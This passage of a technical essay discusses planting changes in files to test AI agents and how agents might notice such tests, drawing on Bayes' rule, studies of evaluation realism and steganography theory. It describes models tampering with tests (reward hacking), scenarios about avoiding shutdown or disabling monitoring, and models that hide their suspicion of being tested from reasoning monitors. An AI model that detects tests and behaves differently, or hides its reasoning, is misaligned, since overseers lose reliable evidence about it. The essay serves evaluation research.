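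An evaluator can use the same effect when checking an altered file. Skepthical's numerical checks include whether the summary agrees with the body, rows and columns add up, percentages sum to 100, and repeated values stay the same. All of these apply to a sales report. A shorter, 471-word prompt that mainly named the kinds of error to look for produced most of the improvement that the detailed instructions did. It also caused more false alarms on astrophysics papers, but an evaluator can dismiss those quickly.

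### Why the detection rates differ

Of the three studies of research papers, Dycke and Gurevych's looked for a change in the average review, while the other two counted the reviews that identified the error. This difference may explain why TreeReview's reviews didn't change significantly in Dycke and Gurevych's study but identified 19% of the flaws in one of the other two, although the two teams also ran it with different models.

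The errors also differed. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors that a reader can locate and check objectively, and usually edited a single spot, so the correct value often remained elsewhere in the paper. Dycke and Gurevych also edited the other passages that stated the same claim, which removed some of the evidence of the error. This often left an overstatement, which is common in real papers. An old total beside new regional figures is closer to the audit's numerical errors, while an old "almost half" beside a share of 40.9% is closer to an overstated finding.

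The models changed as well. The first study used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and others of about that age, and ProReviewer runs on a small 8-billion-parameter model. But newer models aren't uniformly better. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. No study has given all these systems the same errors and instructions, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from each cause.

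An evaluator's safest assumption is that a strong model can find a wrong total if it looks, will often miss a loose description, and may not mention either in its output. A leftover contradiction may make an agent that notices it suspect a test, and it can still give the wrong result if nobody notices.

### How an unnoticed contradiction spoils a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent reads the current sales report or reuses a stored summary. The evaluator lowers North's sales to 90, forgets to update the total, and asks for the company's total sales, expecting the answer 220. The table shows what three agents would report.

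| What the agent does | Old total left at 250 | Total corrected to 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report and copies the total | 250 | 220 |
| Reads the report and adds up the regions | 220 | 220 |
| Reuses a stored answer | 250 | 250 |

If the old total is left in the file, the evaluator can't tell an honest agent that copies it from one that reuses a stored answer. Copying a stated total is reasonable, so the fault lies entirely in the file.

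The error can be large. Let *c* be the share of runs in which an agent reuses a stored answer, and let *k* be the share of the other runs in which it copies the stated total. If the old total remains, the share of runs that return the old answer is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*k*.

If *c* is 10% and *k* is 80%, the evaluator sees the old answer in 82% of runs and may conclude that the agent hardly ever reads its input, when it actually fails to read it in only 10% of runs. Repeating the test won't help, because every run uses the same faulty file. A comparison between two agents would mostly show which one more often does its own addition.

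Asking only for North's sales doesn't fully avoid the problem. An agent that notices the mismatch might reject the 90, just as an agent might dismiss the physiotherapy in the surgeon's record as a clerical error. It could then work back from the total and report 120, which matches the stored answer.

Other questions produce answers that match neither version. For example, an agent that divides 90 by the old total reports North's share as 36%, which is good evidence that it read the changed figure. A grader that accepts only the correct 40.9% would still fail this answer, so the evaluator should look at unexpected answers before scoring them.

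A record of which files the agent opened can help explain a suspicious result. If the agent never opened the report, it can't have copied the old total from it. A record that it did open the report doesn't settle whether it copied the total, because an agent can read a file and still reuse an old summary.

It is better to find the fault before the test. The evaluator can have a fresh agent, with no memory, cache or access to the original, do the same task several times using the altered version. Because the sales figures are private, an answer of 250 almost certainly came from the altered file, which means the evaluator still has a dependent to fix.

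## When a contradiction looks like a test

If the agent notices a leftover contradiction, it may conclude that someone is testing it. The argument has four steps.

1. The agent notices the contradiction.
2. Contradictions are more common in tests than in genuine inputs.
3. The agent therefore considers it more likely that the input is a test.
4. Because it suspects a test, it behaves differently.

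Readers often miss contradictions even when they are looking for them, so the argument can fail at its first step. Even if the agent notices one, the other three steps still need evidence.

### How much suspicion a contradiction justifies

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input is a test once the agent has noticed a contradiction in it. T stands for "the input is a test", G for "the input is genuine" and C for "the agent notices a contradiction".

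P(T | C) = P(C | T) P(T) / [P(C | T) P(T) + P(C | G) P(G)]

P(T) is the prior, the agent's estimate before it notices anything. Suppose the prior is 5% and the agent would notice a contradiction in 40% of tests. If it would also notice a contradiction in 14% of genuine inputs, noticing one raises the estimate to 0.020/(0.020 + 0.133), or 13%. If that 14% were only 1%, the estimate would rise to 0.020/(0.020 + 0.0095), or 68%.

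| Genuine inputs with a noticed contradiction | Estimate from a 5% prior | Estimate from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 50% |
| 14% | 13% | 74% |
| 1% | 68% | 98% |

These numbers are only illustrative. The 14% is the rate at which Sclar and colleagues' detector flagged unedited stories, and it includes false alarms. False alarms belong in the calculation because an agent that wrongly sees a contradiction in a genuine file learns to expect contradictions in genuine files.

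In the first row, contradictions are as common in genuine inputs as in tests, so noticing one gives the agent no evidence that it is being tested. Ordinary errors in genuine material therefore make a planted change harder to recognize. If a company's staff type their sales reports by hand and often forget to update the total, one more wrong total looks like an ordinary mistake. It would stand out if a spreadsheet produced the reports, because the totals would otherwise always be right. An evaluator can read a few genuine reports and count the errors of each kind before deciding which dependents to check most carefully.

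A spotless input can also look suspicious. Suppose 90% of genuine project folders contain something untidy, such as an outdated README or an abandoned comment, but only 40% of test folders do. An agent that starts with a 5% estimate that it is being tested and finds nothing untidy should raise that estimate to 0.030/(0.030 + 0.095), or 24%. An evaluator who corrects every old mistake in a file while planting a change could therefore make the file look less genuine. Leaving the original errors in place is better unless they affect the expected output.

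An agent may not draw the conclusion it should under Bayes' rule. For example, when it sees a wrong total, it may assume someone made a typing mistake and never consider whether it is in a test.

### Tests built from real materials

The best evidence on tidiness and contradictions comes from Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another by playing the user and making up the results of the commands the tested model runs. The auditor normally also invents the system prompt (the tested model's standing instructions), the tools and the codebase, but Kissane and colleagues gave it a library of real ones to copy or adapt.

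They measured the effect with a realism win rate, which they calculated in three steps.

1. Pair the transcript of a test with the transcript of a real session.
2. Tell a judge model that one of the two is a test, and ask it to rank them by realism.
3. Repeat with other real sessions, and record the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic.

If the judge couldn't tell the two kinds apart, the rate would be about 50%. The 25 real sessions were ones Kissane had held with Claude Code.

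In the main experiment, a coding assistant had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test contained a condition that no correct fix could meet. The experiment measured whether the assistant would tamper with that test anyway, a form of reward hacking (getting a pass without doing the work). Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, tested model and judge. Over 50 audits, the average win rate improved from 4.6% with invented materials to 32.8% with real ones, but the judge still identified the audit in about two-thirds of the pairs.

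Kissane and colleagues then looked at the judge's reasoning in cases where it had correctly picked out the test. With real materials, the judge was much less likely to call the transcript "too clean", and it mentioned unrealistic user behaviour and artificial pressure less often. But it mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often. They suggest this is probably because the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the more complicated environments.

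A more detailed scenario is harder to keep consistent because it has more pairs of facts that might conflict. A scenario with *n* facts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 facts and 4,950 for 100. Most pairs are unrelated, but the number of related pairs usually grows as well. Petri's auditor can also introduce contradictions because it writes the result of each command itself. For example, it might list a file called `config.py` in a folder and later report that no such file exists, which a real computer would not do.

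An evaluator who plants a change in a copy of a real project can avoid that difficulty by letting the agent run real commands on real files. The project then keeps its natural untidiness, and the only new contradictions are those the evaluator's edits create. However, a real project has more places where these can go unnoticed than a short invented file does.

The analysis of the judge's reasoning covers only one audit scenario and four features the researchers picked after skimming the judge's explanations. It therefore only suggests that tidiness and contradictions both make a test look artificial, and it doesn't show how much either one matters.

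### When the task is the clue

A realistic environment doesn't help much if the task itself looks like a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) call a model's awareness of being tested "task-driven" when it comes from the task and "environment-driven" when it comes from details such as fake tool results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where they work, is a government body that tests advanced models.

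To separate the two, they summarised tasks that their own staff had given Claude Code and reran them in a simulated environment. They then showed models pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was simulated. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the simulated task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models identified the test more often.

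Kissane and colleagues found something similar when they tested a scenario in which an assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and can prevent it. Even with real materials, the win rate was close to zero. A more detailed and realistic version of the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

A test that uses a planted change can give the agent its ordinary task, which makes the test harder to recognize. A request for the monthly sales summary, for example, looks the same in a test as in real use. Any clue that it is a test has to come from the file or its surroundings, so the quality of the edits matters more.

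When Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), the judge also sometimes confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as tests. When they had the judge compare pairs of real transcripts, it tended to rate conversations with harmful requests as less realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

A model that calls the altered sales report a test may have said the same about the original, so the evaluator should check its response to both versions. Suspicion of both versions is less of a problem than suspicion caused by the edit because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a model that would also be suspicious of the task in real use can still behave normally in the test.

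### Rewriting a scenario until it looks real

An evaluator might try to remove the clues by asking a model what looks wrong and rewriting the input. Ivanov and Kadochnikov (2025), in *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, automated this. They started with scenarios from the safety organisation Apollo Research. In these, a model's instructions give it one goal, but it discovers that the company's managers want another and has a chance to switch off the monitoring that enforces the managers' goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the probability that each scenario was a test, an editor model used Claude's reasons to rewrite the scenario, and Claude judged the new version.

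The original scenarios scored between 0.90 and 0.98. After three to five rewrites, the scores were the same, even though the scenarios had changed so much that they barely worked as tests. The researchers then made the scenarios longer, softened the dilemmas, changed the user's goal partway through, and added jargon and typing errors. Together, these changes lowered the scores to between 0.80 and 0.90. For comparison, most of the researchers' own real prompts scored between 0.10 and 0.35.

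Claude cited a direct contradiction in 97% of its explanations, more often than any other reason. The contradiction was between two sets of instructions rather than two facts, so it is weaker support for the argument about planted changes than it may seem. It also appeared alongside other clues, including threats to the model (89%) and references to monitoring (83%). In 31% of explanations, Claude mentioned that the scenario contained every element needed for a perfect test, which is similar to the complaint that a transcript is too clean.

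In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers added that Claude stopped treating the scenario as a test when the editor didn't have to preserve the conflict. But the researchers couldn't remove the conflict, because it was what they wanted to test. By contrast, an evaluator who plants a change in a sales report can correct the wrong total that results and leave the test intact.

### How asking affects the answer

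All these scores come from asking models about tests. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that such a question may create the awareness it is meant to measure. A commenter on Ivanov and Kadochnikov's post made the same point in terms of Bayes' rule, saying that the question may lead a model that would normally assume it is in real use to start from roughly even odds that it is being tested.

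The 50% column in the earlier table shows how much the starting estimate matters. With contradictions in 14% of genuine inputs, noticing one raises the estimated chance of a test to 74% if the model starts from even odds, but only to 13% if it starts from 5%. Similarly, a model that starts from even odds and then puts the chance of a test at 80% has found evidence that is four times as likely in a test as in genuine use. From a 5% prior, the same evidence would give 4/(4 + 19), or 17%.

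This conversion assumes that the models' numbers behave like real probabilities, and they may not. Another commenter, who had worked on similar measurements, reported that recent Claude models usually gave either a high or a low number. If so, a fall from 0.95 to 0.83 could mean a scenario is close to the point where the estimate suddenly drops.

A comparison of the original and altered versions is more reliable than either score alone, because the question affects both.

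### Which clues models use

Small models seem to recognise tests mainly by their format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. For models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format (such as multiple-choice options) or artificial details (such as made-up websites). Near 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, while the share that concerned recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%.

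If this trend continues in larger models, fixing a file's surface details will do less to disguise a test. But Singh and Chaudhary only tested models far smaller than the largest current ones, and the prompts were short questions and conversations, not working files. Their four categories also don't include internal contradictions.

Ivanov later observed informally that a model asked twice why a prompt looks like a test may cite completely different features the second time. So the fact that Claude often complained about contradictory instructions doesn't prove that they caused its judgement. The same doubt applies to the inconsistent tool results in Kissane and colleagues' study.

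None of these studies isolates the effect of a factual contradiction on whether a model suspects a test. An experimenter would need three versions of the same real file to do that: the original, an altered version with everything that depends on the change updated, and the same altered version with one of those details left as it was. If models judged the third version a test more often than the second, the contradiction would be the cause. Comparing the first two would show whether the rewriting had left other traces.

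### Suspicion that a model doesn't mention

An evaluator who reads the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, instead of asking the agent, will miss many cases in which it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI results for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

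The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* offers one hypothesis about the cause of such silence in later Claude models. Anthropic accidentally trained some of them on their written reasoning, which may have taught them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

Researchers have also tried to detect suspicion from a model's internal activity, often with linear probes, which are simple formulas that look for a pattern associated with tests. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes can pick up such a pattern. It is hard to check whether a probe is right about a particular prompt, because nobody knows what the model recognised.

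To provide the missing answers, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it to leave both the symbol and any mention of tests out of its reasoning. The symbol in the final answer shows whether the model believed it was being evaluated, and the probes have to predict the symbol from earlier internal activity. Neither the ten probes nor two newer kinds of method predicted it reliably.

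Even the symbol is an imperfect sign of suspicion in agents. When a prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of its answers to scenarios about misbehaving agents. For the ordinary version of Qwen, 13.5% of answers to those scenarios had contained open suspicion of a test. The trained model mostly reacts to exam questions, so these results provide little evidence about whether probes could detect suspicion caused by a wrong total.

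An evaluator therefore can't treat silence as proof that the agent suspected nothing. Nor is there yet an internal measurement that would settle it.

### Whether suspicion changes what the agent does

Telling a model that it is in a test can change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports on four models in six languages. A note saying the conversation was a scored safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points and of harmless requests by 3.9. A note that only mentioned logging for service quality raised them by 2.5 and 0.4 points. A wrong total is a much weaker hint than either note, so its effect could be even smaller.

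Other experiments changed how strongly a model suspected it was being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), by contrast, making test prompts look more like real use reduced deceptive answers by 25.49% and raised refusals by 12.82%. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a suspicious model will always behave better.

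In Kissane and colleagues' study, the large rise in realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 tampered slightly more, but the uncertainty was large. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in. At a win rate of 32.8%, the tests may also have remained recognisable enough for the model to behave as before.

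Ivanov and Africa (2026) report that their newer tests, LURE, are much harder to distinguish from real use than common benchmarks. Ivanov wrote in a forum comment that making a highly realistic benchmark less realistic did not change the models' behaviour, though he knew of another paper in which a similar change did.

These experiments mostly measured refusals, deception and sabotage, where a model can easily guess which behaviour would look good. None of them measured whether an agent reads more carefully than usual, which is the worry in a planted-change test.

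An agent that returns a stored summary without opening the sales report can't notice that the total is wrong, so the evaluator will still catch that agent. But an agent that reads part of the report might notice that the regional figures don't add up to the total. It might then reread the whole file and discard last month's sentences, which it would otherwise have reused.

The agent could do all of this without suspecting a test, because a wrong total is a good reason to check a report. The contradiction would then have changed the agent's behaviour without involving the argument's second and third steps.

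## How the size of an edit affects detection

An agent can detect a planted change by noticing a contradiction in dependent material that the evaluator left alone, or an editing trace in material that the evaluator revised. Revising more of the dependent material makes contradictions less likely but editing traces more likely.

### A model of the two risks

Suppose a planted change makes *m* dependents wrong, and the evaluator revises *k* of them. Let *q* be the chance that the agent notices any one revision, and *r* the chance that it notices any one leftover contradiction. If these chances are independent, the agent misses every revision with probability (1 − *q*)^*k* and every contradiction with probability (1 − *r*)^(*m* − *k*). The chance that it notices at least one of them is therefore

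1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* (1 − *r*)^(*m* − *k*).

Revising one more dependent replaces a factor of 1 − *r* with 1 − *q*, which makes detection less likely exactly when *r* is greater than *q*. The table uses invented values of *q* = 2% and *r* = 10% for illustration.

| Dependents | Detection if the evaluator revises none | Detection if the evaluator revises all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
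| 30 | 96% | 45% |

Revising everything is much safer in each row, but the risk still grows with the number of dependents, so a fact with three dependents is a better choice than a fact with ten.

In a real file, *q* and *r* differ from one dependent to the next, and the evaluator can compare them for each one. Updating a total leaves almost no trace because it only replaces one number with another, and anyone who adds up the regions will notice if the total is left unchanged. The choice is less clear for the phrase "almost half", because a reader may accept it beside a share of 40.9%, and a clumsy replacement could stand out.

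The comparison covers only detection, but a contradiction the agent doesn't notice can also spoil the result, so the evaluator should still revise any dependent detail that the agent might copy into its output.

### When the chances are not independent

An agent that checks one sum will probably check the others, and an agent that skims will miss them all. Suppose half of all runs are careful, with *r* = 20% and *q* = 4%, and the other half notice nothing. The averages are still 10% and 2%, but with ten dependents, the chance of detection falls from 65% to 45% if the evaluator revises none of them, and from 18% to 17% if the evaluator revises all of them.

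The probability of noticing at least one thing is at least the largest single chance and at most the sum of the chances, regardless of how they are related. For ten dependents, this gives a range of 2% to 20% after revising all of them and 10% to 100% after revising none. The ranges overlap, so revising none could in theory be safer. That would require an agent that notices either all the contradictions or none of them, but notices different editing traces in different runs.

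The formula also assumes that revising one dependent doesn't affect the others. Suppose the sales report gave North's share as 48%. If the evaluator lowers North's sales from 120 to 90 but leaves the total at 250, the 48% conflicts only with North's figure, because 48% of 250 is still 120. Once the evaluator corrects the total to 220, the 48% conflicts with the total as well.

If the evaluator revises *k* of the *m* statements that depend on the planted change, *k* + 1 statements (including the change itself) agree with the new value and *m* − *k* agree with the old one, so up to (*k* + 1)(*m* − *k*) pairs could conflict. With ten dependents, that is 10 pairs after no revisions, 30 after four or five, and 0 after ten. The actual numbers would be lower because most pairs in a real file are unrelated, but a half-finished revision can still leave more conflicts than no revision. FlawedFictions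 can't show how detection grows with the number of conflicts, because it excludes stories with more than five changes.

### How far to move the value

The size of the change to the planted value also affects detection. The table compares three new figures for North, which originally sold 120. The last column uses the illustrative *q* of 2% and assumes the evaluator revises every statement that fails.

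| North's sales | Statements that fail | Questions with a new answer | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Total | What were total sales? | 2% |
| 90 | Total, "almost half", bonus | Also: did North pass its target? | 6% |
| 70 | Total, "almost half", bonus, "largest region" | Also: which region was largest? | 8% |

A safer change can leave a stored answer undetected. For example, a stored answer to "Which region was largest?" would still be correct at 110 and at 90, so only the change to 70 would expose it.

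The evaluator can sometimes avoid this trade-off by asking a different question. If the agent's usual summary includes the total, lowering North to 110 is enough, because a stored answer would give 250 instead of 240. If the question has to be about the largest region, lowering North to 79 works as well as lowering it to 70. Raising South from 80 to 121 would also change the answer, and it would make three statements false instead of four because North would keep its bonus.

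A large change can also look odd even in a consistent file. Suppose North's monthly sales follow a normal distribution with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 15. Sales would be 110 or lower in about a quarter of months, 90 or lower in about one month in 44, and 70 or lower in only about one month in 2,300. Revising the rest of the report can't hide how unusual a figure of 70 is, although a believable reason for the drop might make it less surprising.

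### Detection as a statistical test

Comparing an input with typical genuine inputs is a statistical test. Any detector, whether a person, a model or a formula, flags some inputs as altered and passes the rest. Its detection rate is the share of altered inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs it flags.

The total variation distance between genuine and altered inputs limits how well any detector can do. To find it, consider every possible set of inputs and compare the chance that an altered input belongs to the set with the chance that a genuine one does. The distance is the largest difference between those two chances. Since the inputs that a detector flags are one such set,

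detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ total variation distance.

For example, suppose 10% of genuine reports and 30% of altered ones contain a wrong total, and the two kinds are otherwise the same. The distance between them is 0.2. A detector that flags every wrong total catches 30% of the altered reports and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones, and no detector can achieve a gap of more than 20 percentage points between those two rates.

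The limit describes the best possible detector, which knows exactly how common every kind of input is. A working agent knows much less, so it may not notice an edit even when the distance is large. A small distance does protect the evaluator. But tests with particular judges, such as the realism win rate, can show that the distance is large but not that it is small, because a better judge might find a difference the first one missed.

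An evaluator can avoid any sign of editing by generating reports from scratch. If a program picks North's sales at random and builds the whole report from that number, a report with sales of 90 comes from the same process as one with sales of 120. The agent might still recognise both as artificial.

### Cachin's model of hidden messages

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph. The sender makes small changes to the original, called the cover, and a warden inspects the result to try to tell whether it contains a message. For planted changes, the evaluator is the sender and the agent is the warden.

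Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test and measured security by relative entropy. If P(*x*) is the probability of an object *x* among genuine covers and Q(*x*) is its probability among altered ones, the relative entropy is

D = Σ P(*x*) ln[P(*x*) / Q(*x*)].

D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and then no detector can do better than guessing. When D is above zero, it sets a limit on errors. A detector with false-alarm rate *α* and miss rate *β* must satisfy

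*α* ln[*α* / (1 − *β*)] + (1 − *α*) ln[(1 − *α*) / *β*] ≤ D.

If the detector never raises a false alarm, this simplifies to *β* ≥ e^(−D). At D = 0.1, the detector then misses at least 90% of the altered objects.

### The square-root law

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains that when altered covers don't match genuine ones exactly, the amount a sender can safely hide grows with the square root of the cover's size. A photograph with 100 times as many pixels can then safely hide only about 10 times as much, whereas an exact match would allow 100 times as much.

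A string of random bits shows why. Suppose each bit is normally 1 with probability 0.5, and the sender replaces some of them with bits that are 1 with probability 0.7. Each replacement raises the expected number of 1s by 0.2. The warden counts the 1s and compares the excess with the normal random variation.

| Bits in the string | Bits replaced | Expected extra 1s | Standard deviation | Excess in standard deviations |
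|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 4 |

Replacing 1% of the bits is fairly safe in the short string, where the resulting excess of 0.4 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from chance. It is very risky in the long string, where the excess is an obvious 4 standard deviations, because the excess grows in proportion to the length while random variation grows only with its square root.

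In *Imperfect Stegosystems*, Filler (2011) derives the same result from relative entropy, D. If the sender replaces a small share of the bits, *c* out of *n*, D is approximately proportional to *c*²/*n*. Doubling *c* therefore quadruples D, and D stays constant if *c* grows in proportion to √*n*.

The bits in a real photograph depend on one another. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) proved the square root law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it. Their proof relies on three main assumptions.

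- The cover is a stationary Markov chain, which means that each element depends directly only on the previous one and the same probabilities apply throughout.
- The sender's changes to different elements are independent of one another.
- The altered covers don't match the genuine ones exactly.

Experiments on real images agree with the law quite well. Filler reproduces measurements of the largest message that kept a detector's error rate fixed. On JPEG images of different sizes, this maximum grew as the image size to the power of 0.53 or 0.54; the law predicts 0.5.

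Researchers disagree about how widely the square root law applies. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls it robust as a rule of thumb. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) calls the assumptions behind the proofs fairly restrictive and points to other models in which the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) says that an image's content matters as well as its size, since a plain image hides changes less safely than a heavily textured one.

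### Whether the law applies to documents

The closest equivalent in text is hiding a message by choosing between synonyms, one of several methods that *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes. A sender might write "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. Each choice doesn't change the meaning, so the sender can make it more or less independently of the others.

The edits that support a planted change all follow from one fact, so they aren't independent. They also change the meaning, so a reader can catch a mistake by comparing two lines, without any statistics. Extra 1s become harder to detect in a longer string, but a total of 250 for figures that add up to 220 is wrong in a document of any length. A longer document may make the contradiction harder to find, especially if the two lines are far apart, but the law doesn't cover this limit on the reader's attention.

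The law is more relevant to editing traces too faint to notice one at a time, such as a slight preference for certain words. The two-risk model leaves these out because it assumes the agent notices each revision separately or not at all. For these traces, the number of edits matters relative to the length of the document.

A longer document often has more dependents. If a 100-sentence report needs three revisions, a 10,000-sentence report with dependents at the same rate needs 300. Under the square-root law, only about 30 revisions in the longer report would be as hard to detect as three in the shorter one. The 300 revisions would therefore be easier to detect, even though they change the same share of the text. If the fact has only three dependents in the longer report, the extra text helps to hide the revisions. An evaluator can therefore benefit from a long document only by choosing a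 fact that the rest of the document rarely uses.

These numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect. Real documents don't meet the law's assumptions, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate how many sentences are safe to revise.

### What experiments have measured

A literature search found no measurements of how detection of planted facts in text varies with the size of the edit. The closest evidence comes from programs designed to detect whether a language model has polished a person's writing. These programs check for a model's style, so the results apply to traces of editing rather than contradictions.

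Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish 300 human-written texts. They asked the models to change between 1% and 75% of the words, though the models may have changed more or less than requested. One detector, GLTR, flagged 6.83% of the unedited texts and 26.85% of those with a requested change of only 1%. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 10.07% of texts when the requested change was 1% and 9.59% when it was 75%. For these detectors, whether a model had edited a text seemed to matter more than how much of the text it had changed.

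Other detectors respond more gradually. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o scored 99.2% on unpolished articles. Its score fell to 95.26% after 10% polishing by LLaMA-3 70B and to 87.04% after 25%. *SnapJudge* (2026) compared detector scores with the amount of AI editing across several datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.345 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.624 for the paper's own detector.

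Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate the share of words that a model edited from how heavily it edited them. Multiplying the two gives an overall score, which is not a probability of detection. On Saha and Feizi's texts, the average score rose from 0.085 for the lightest polishing to 0.317 for the heaviest, mostly because the models changed more words.

Who made the edits mattered much more. When people revised their own essays, the average score barely moved, from 0.01087 to 0.01089. When a language model edited essays from the same set, the average was 0.594. An evaluator who repairs a file by hand may therefore leave much less of this kind of trace than one who asks a model to rewrite it.

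*Style as a Confound* (2026) found that professional human editing of academic papers written by non-native English speakers raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Heavier editing made both effects stronger.

The kind of edit also matters. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, analysed 273,420 edited texts and found that AI editing leaves a different trace from AI writing. Simple measures of style distinguished edited texts from fully generated ones much better than from human ones.

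All these studies polished whole passages for style. Replacing 120 with 90 and 250 with 220 changes only the numbers, so a style detector would have very little to find. Rewriting the bonus sentence gives it slightly more. A working agent also isn't a trained detector, and it normally has no reason to look for polished prose.

An experimenter could measure the missing curve by planting changes with 1, 3, 10 and 30 dependents in real files. Each change would have three versions, with all, half or none of the dependents revised. Comparing how often an agent flags each version with how often it flags the original would give estimates of *q* and *r* and show whether partial revision is as risky as the count of conflicting pairs suggests.

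### Repeated tests

A detection risk that is acceptable in one test can become large over many. With three revised dependents and *q* = 2%, the chance of detection is 6% in one test, about 45% over ten and about 70% over twenty, if the tests are independent. The cumulative risk matters most for an agent that keeps notes between tasks.

An agent with a memory could also combine clues that are too weak to mean anything separately. Ker describes the same problem when a sender spreads a message over many images and the warden pools evidence from all of them. Relative entropy adds up across independent objects. If each altered report has D = 0.02, a detector with no false alarms must miss at least 98% of the altered reports when it judges them one at a time. If it judges 100 reports together, either all altered or all unaltered, its minimum chance of missing the alteration falls to e^(−2), or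 about 14%.

According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender who uses *n* images must keep the total message length proportional to √*n* to avoid almost certain detection. If planted changes behave the same way, and altering 10 reports in 100 is just safe enough, then only about 100 in 10,000 could be altered safely. The evaluator would have to cut the testing rate from 10% of reports to 1%.

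This is a pessimistic estimate, because it assumes a warden who knows what genuine and altered reports look like and combines the evidence perfectly. In 2010, Ker wrote that researchers didn't yet have good ways to pool evidence. An agent with a few notes about past tasks would probably do much worse than the ideal warden.

Predictable changes would be easier for the agent to detect. Ker notes that the square-root law holds only if the secret key, which tells the recipient where the message is, grows at least in proportion to the message. A shorter key leaves so few possible hiding places that the warden can search them. Likewise, an evaluator who always lowers the first figure by a quarter gives the agent only one place to check, which is another reason to vary the edits.

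Over repeated tests, an edit can also conflict with other files. If the evaluator lowers North's March sales to 90, the April report may still compare April with a March figure of 120, and the annual total will include the original figure. An agent that remembers the altered March report could notice either conflict, even if that report was internally consistent. The evaluator can carry the change through all the later reports, or run the test in a separate copy of the agent's workspace and afterward delete that copy and any notes the agent made.
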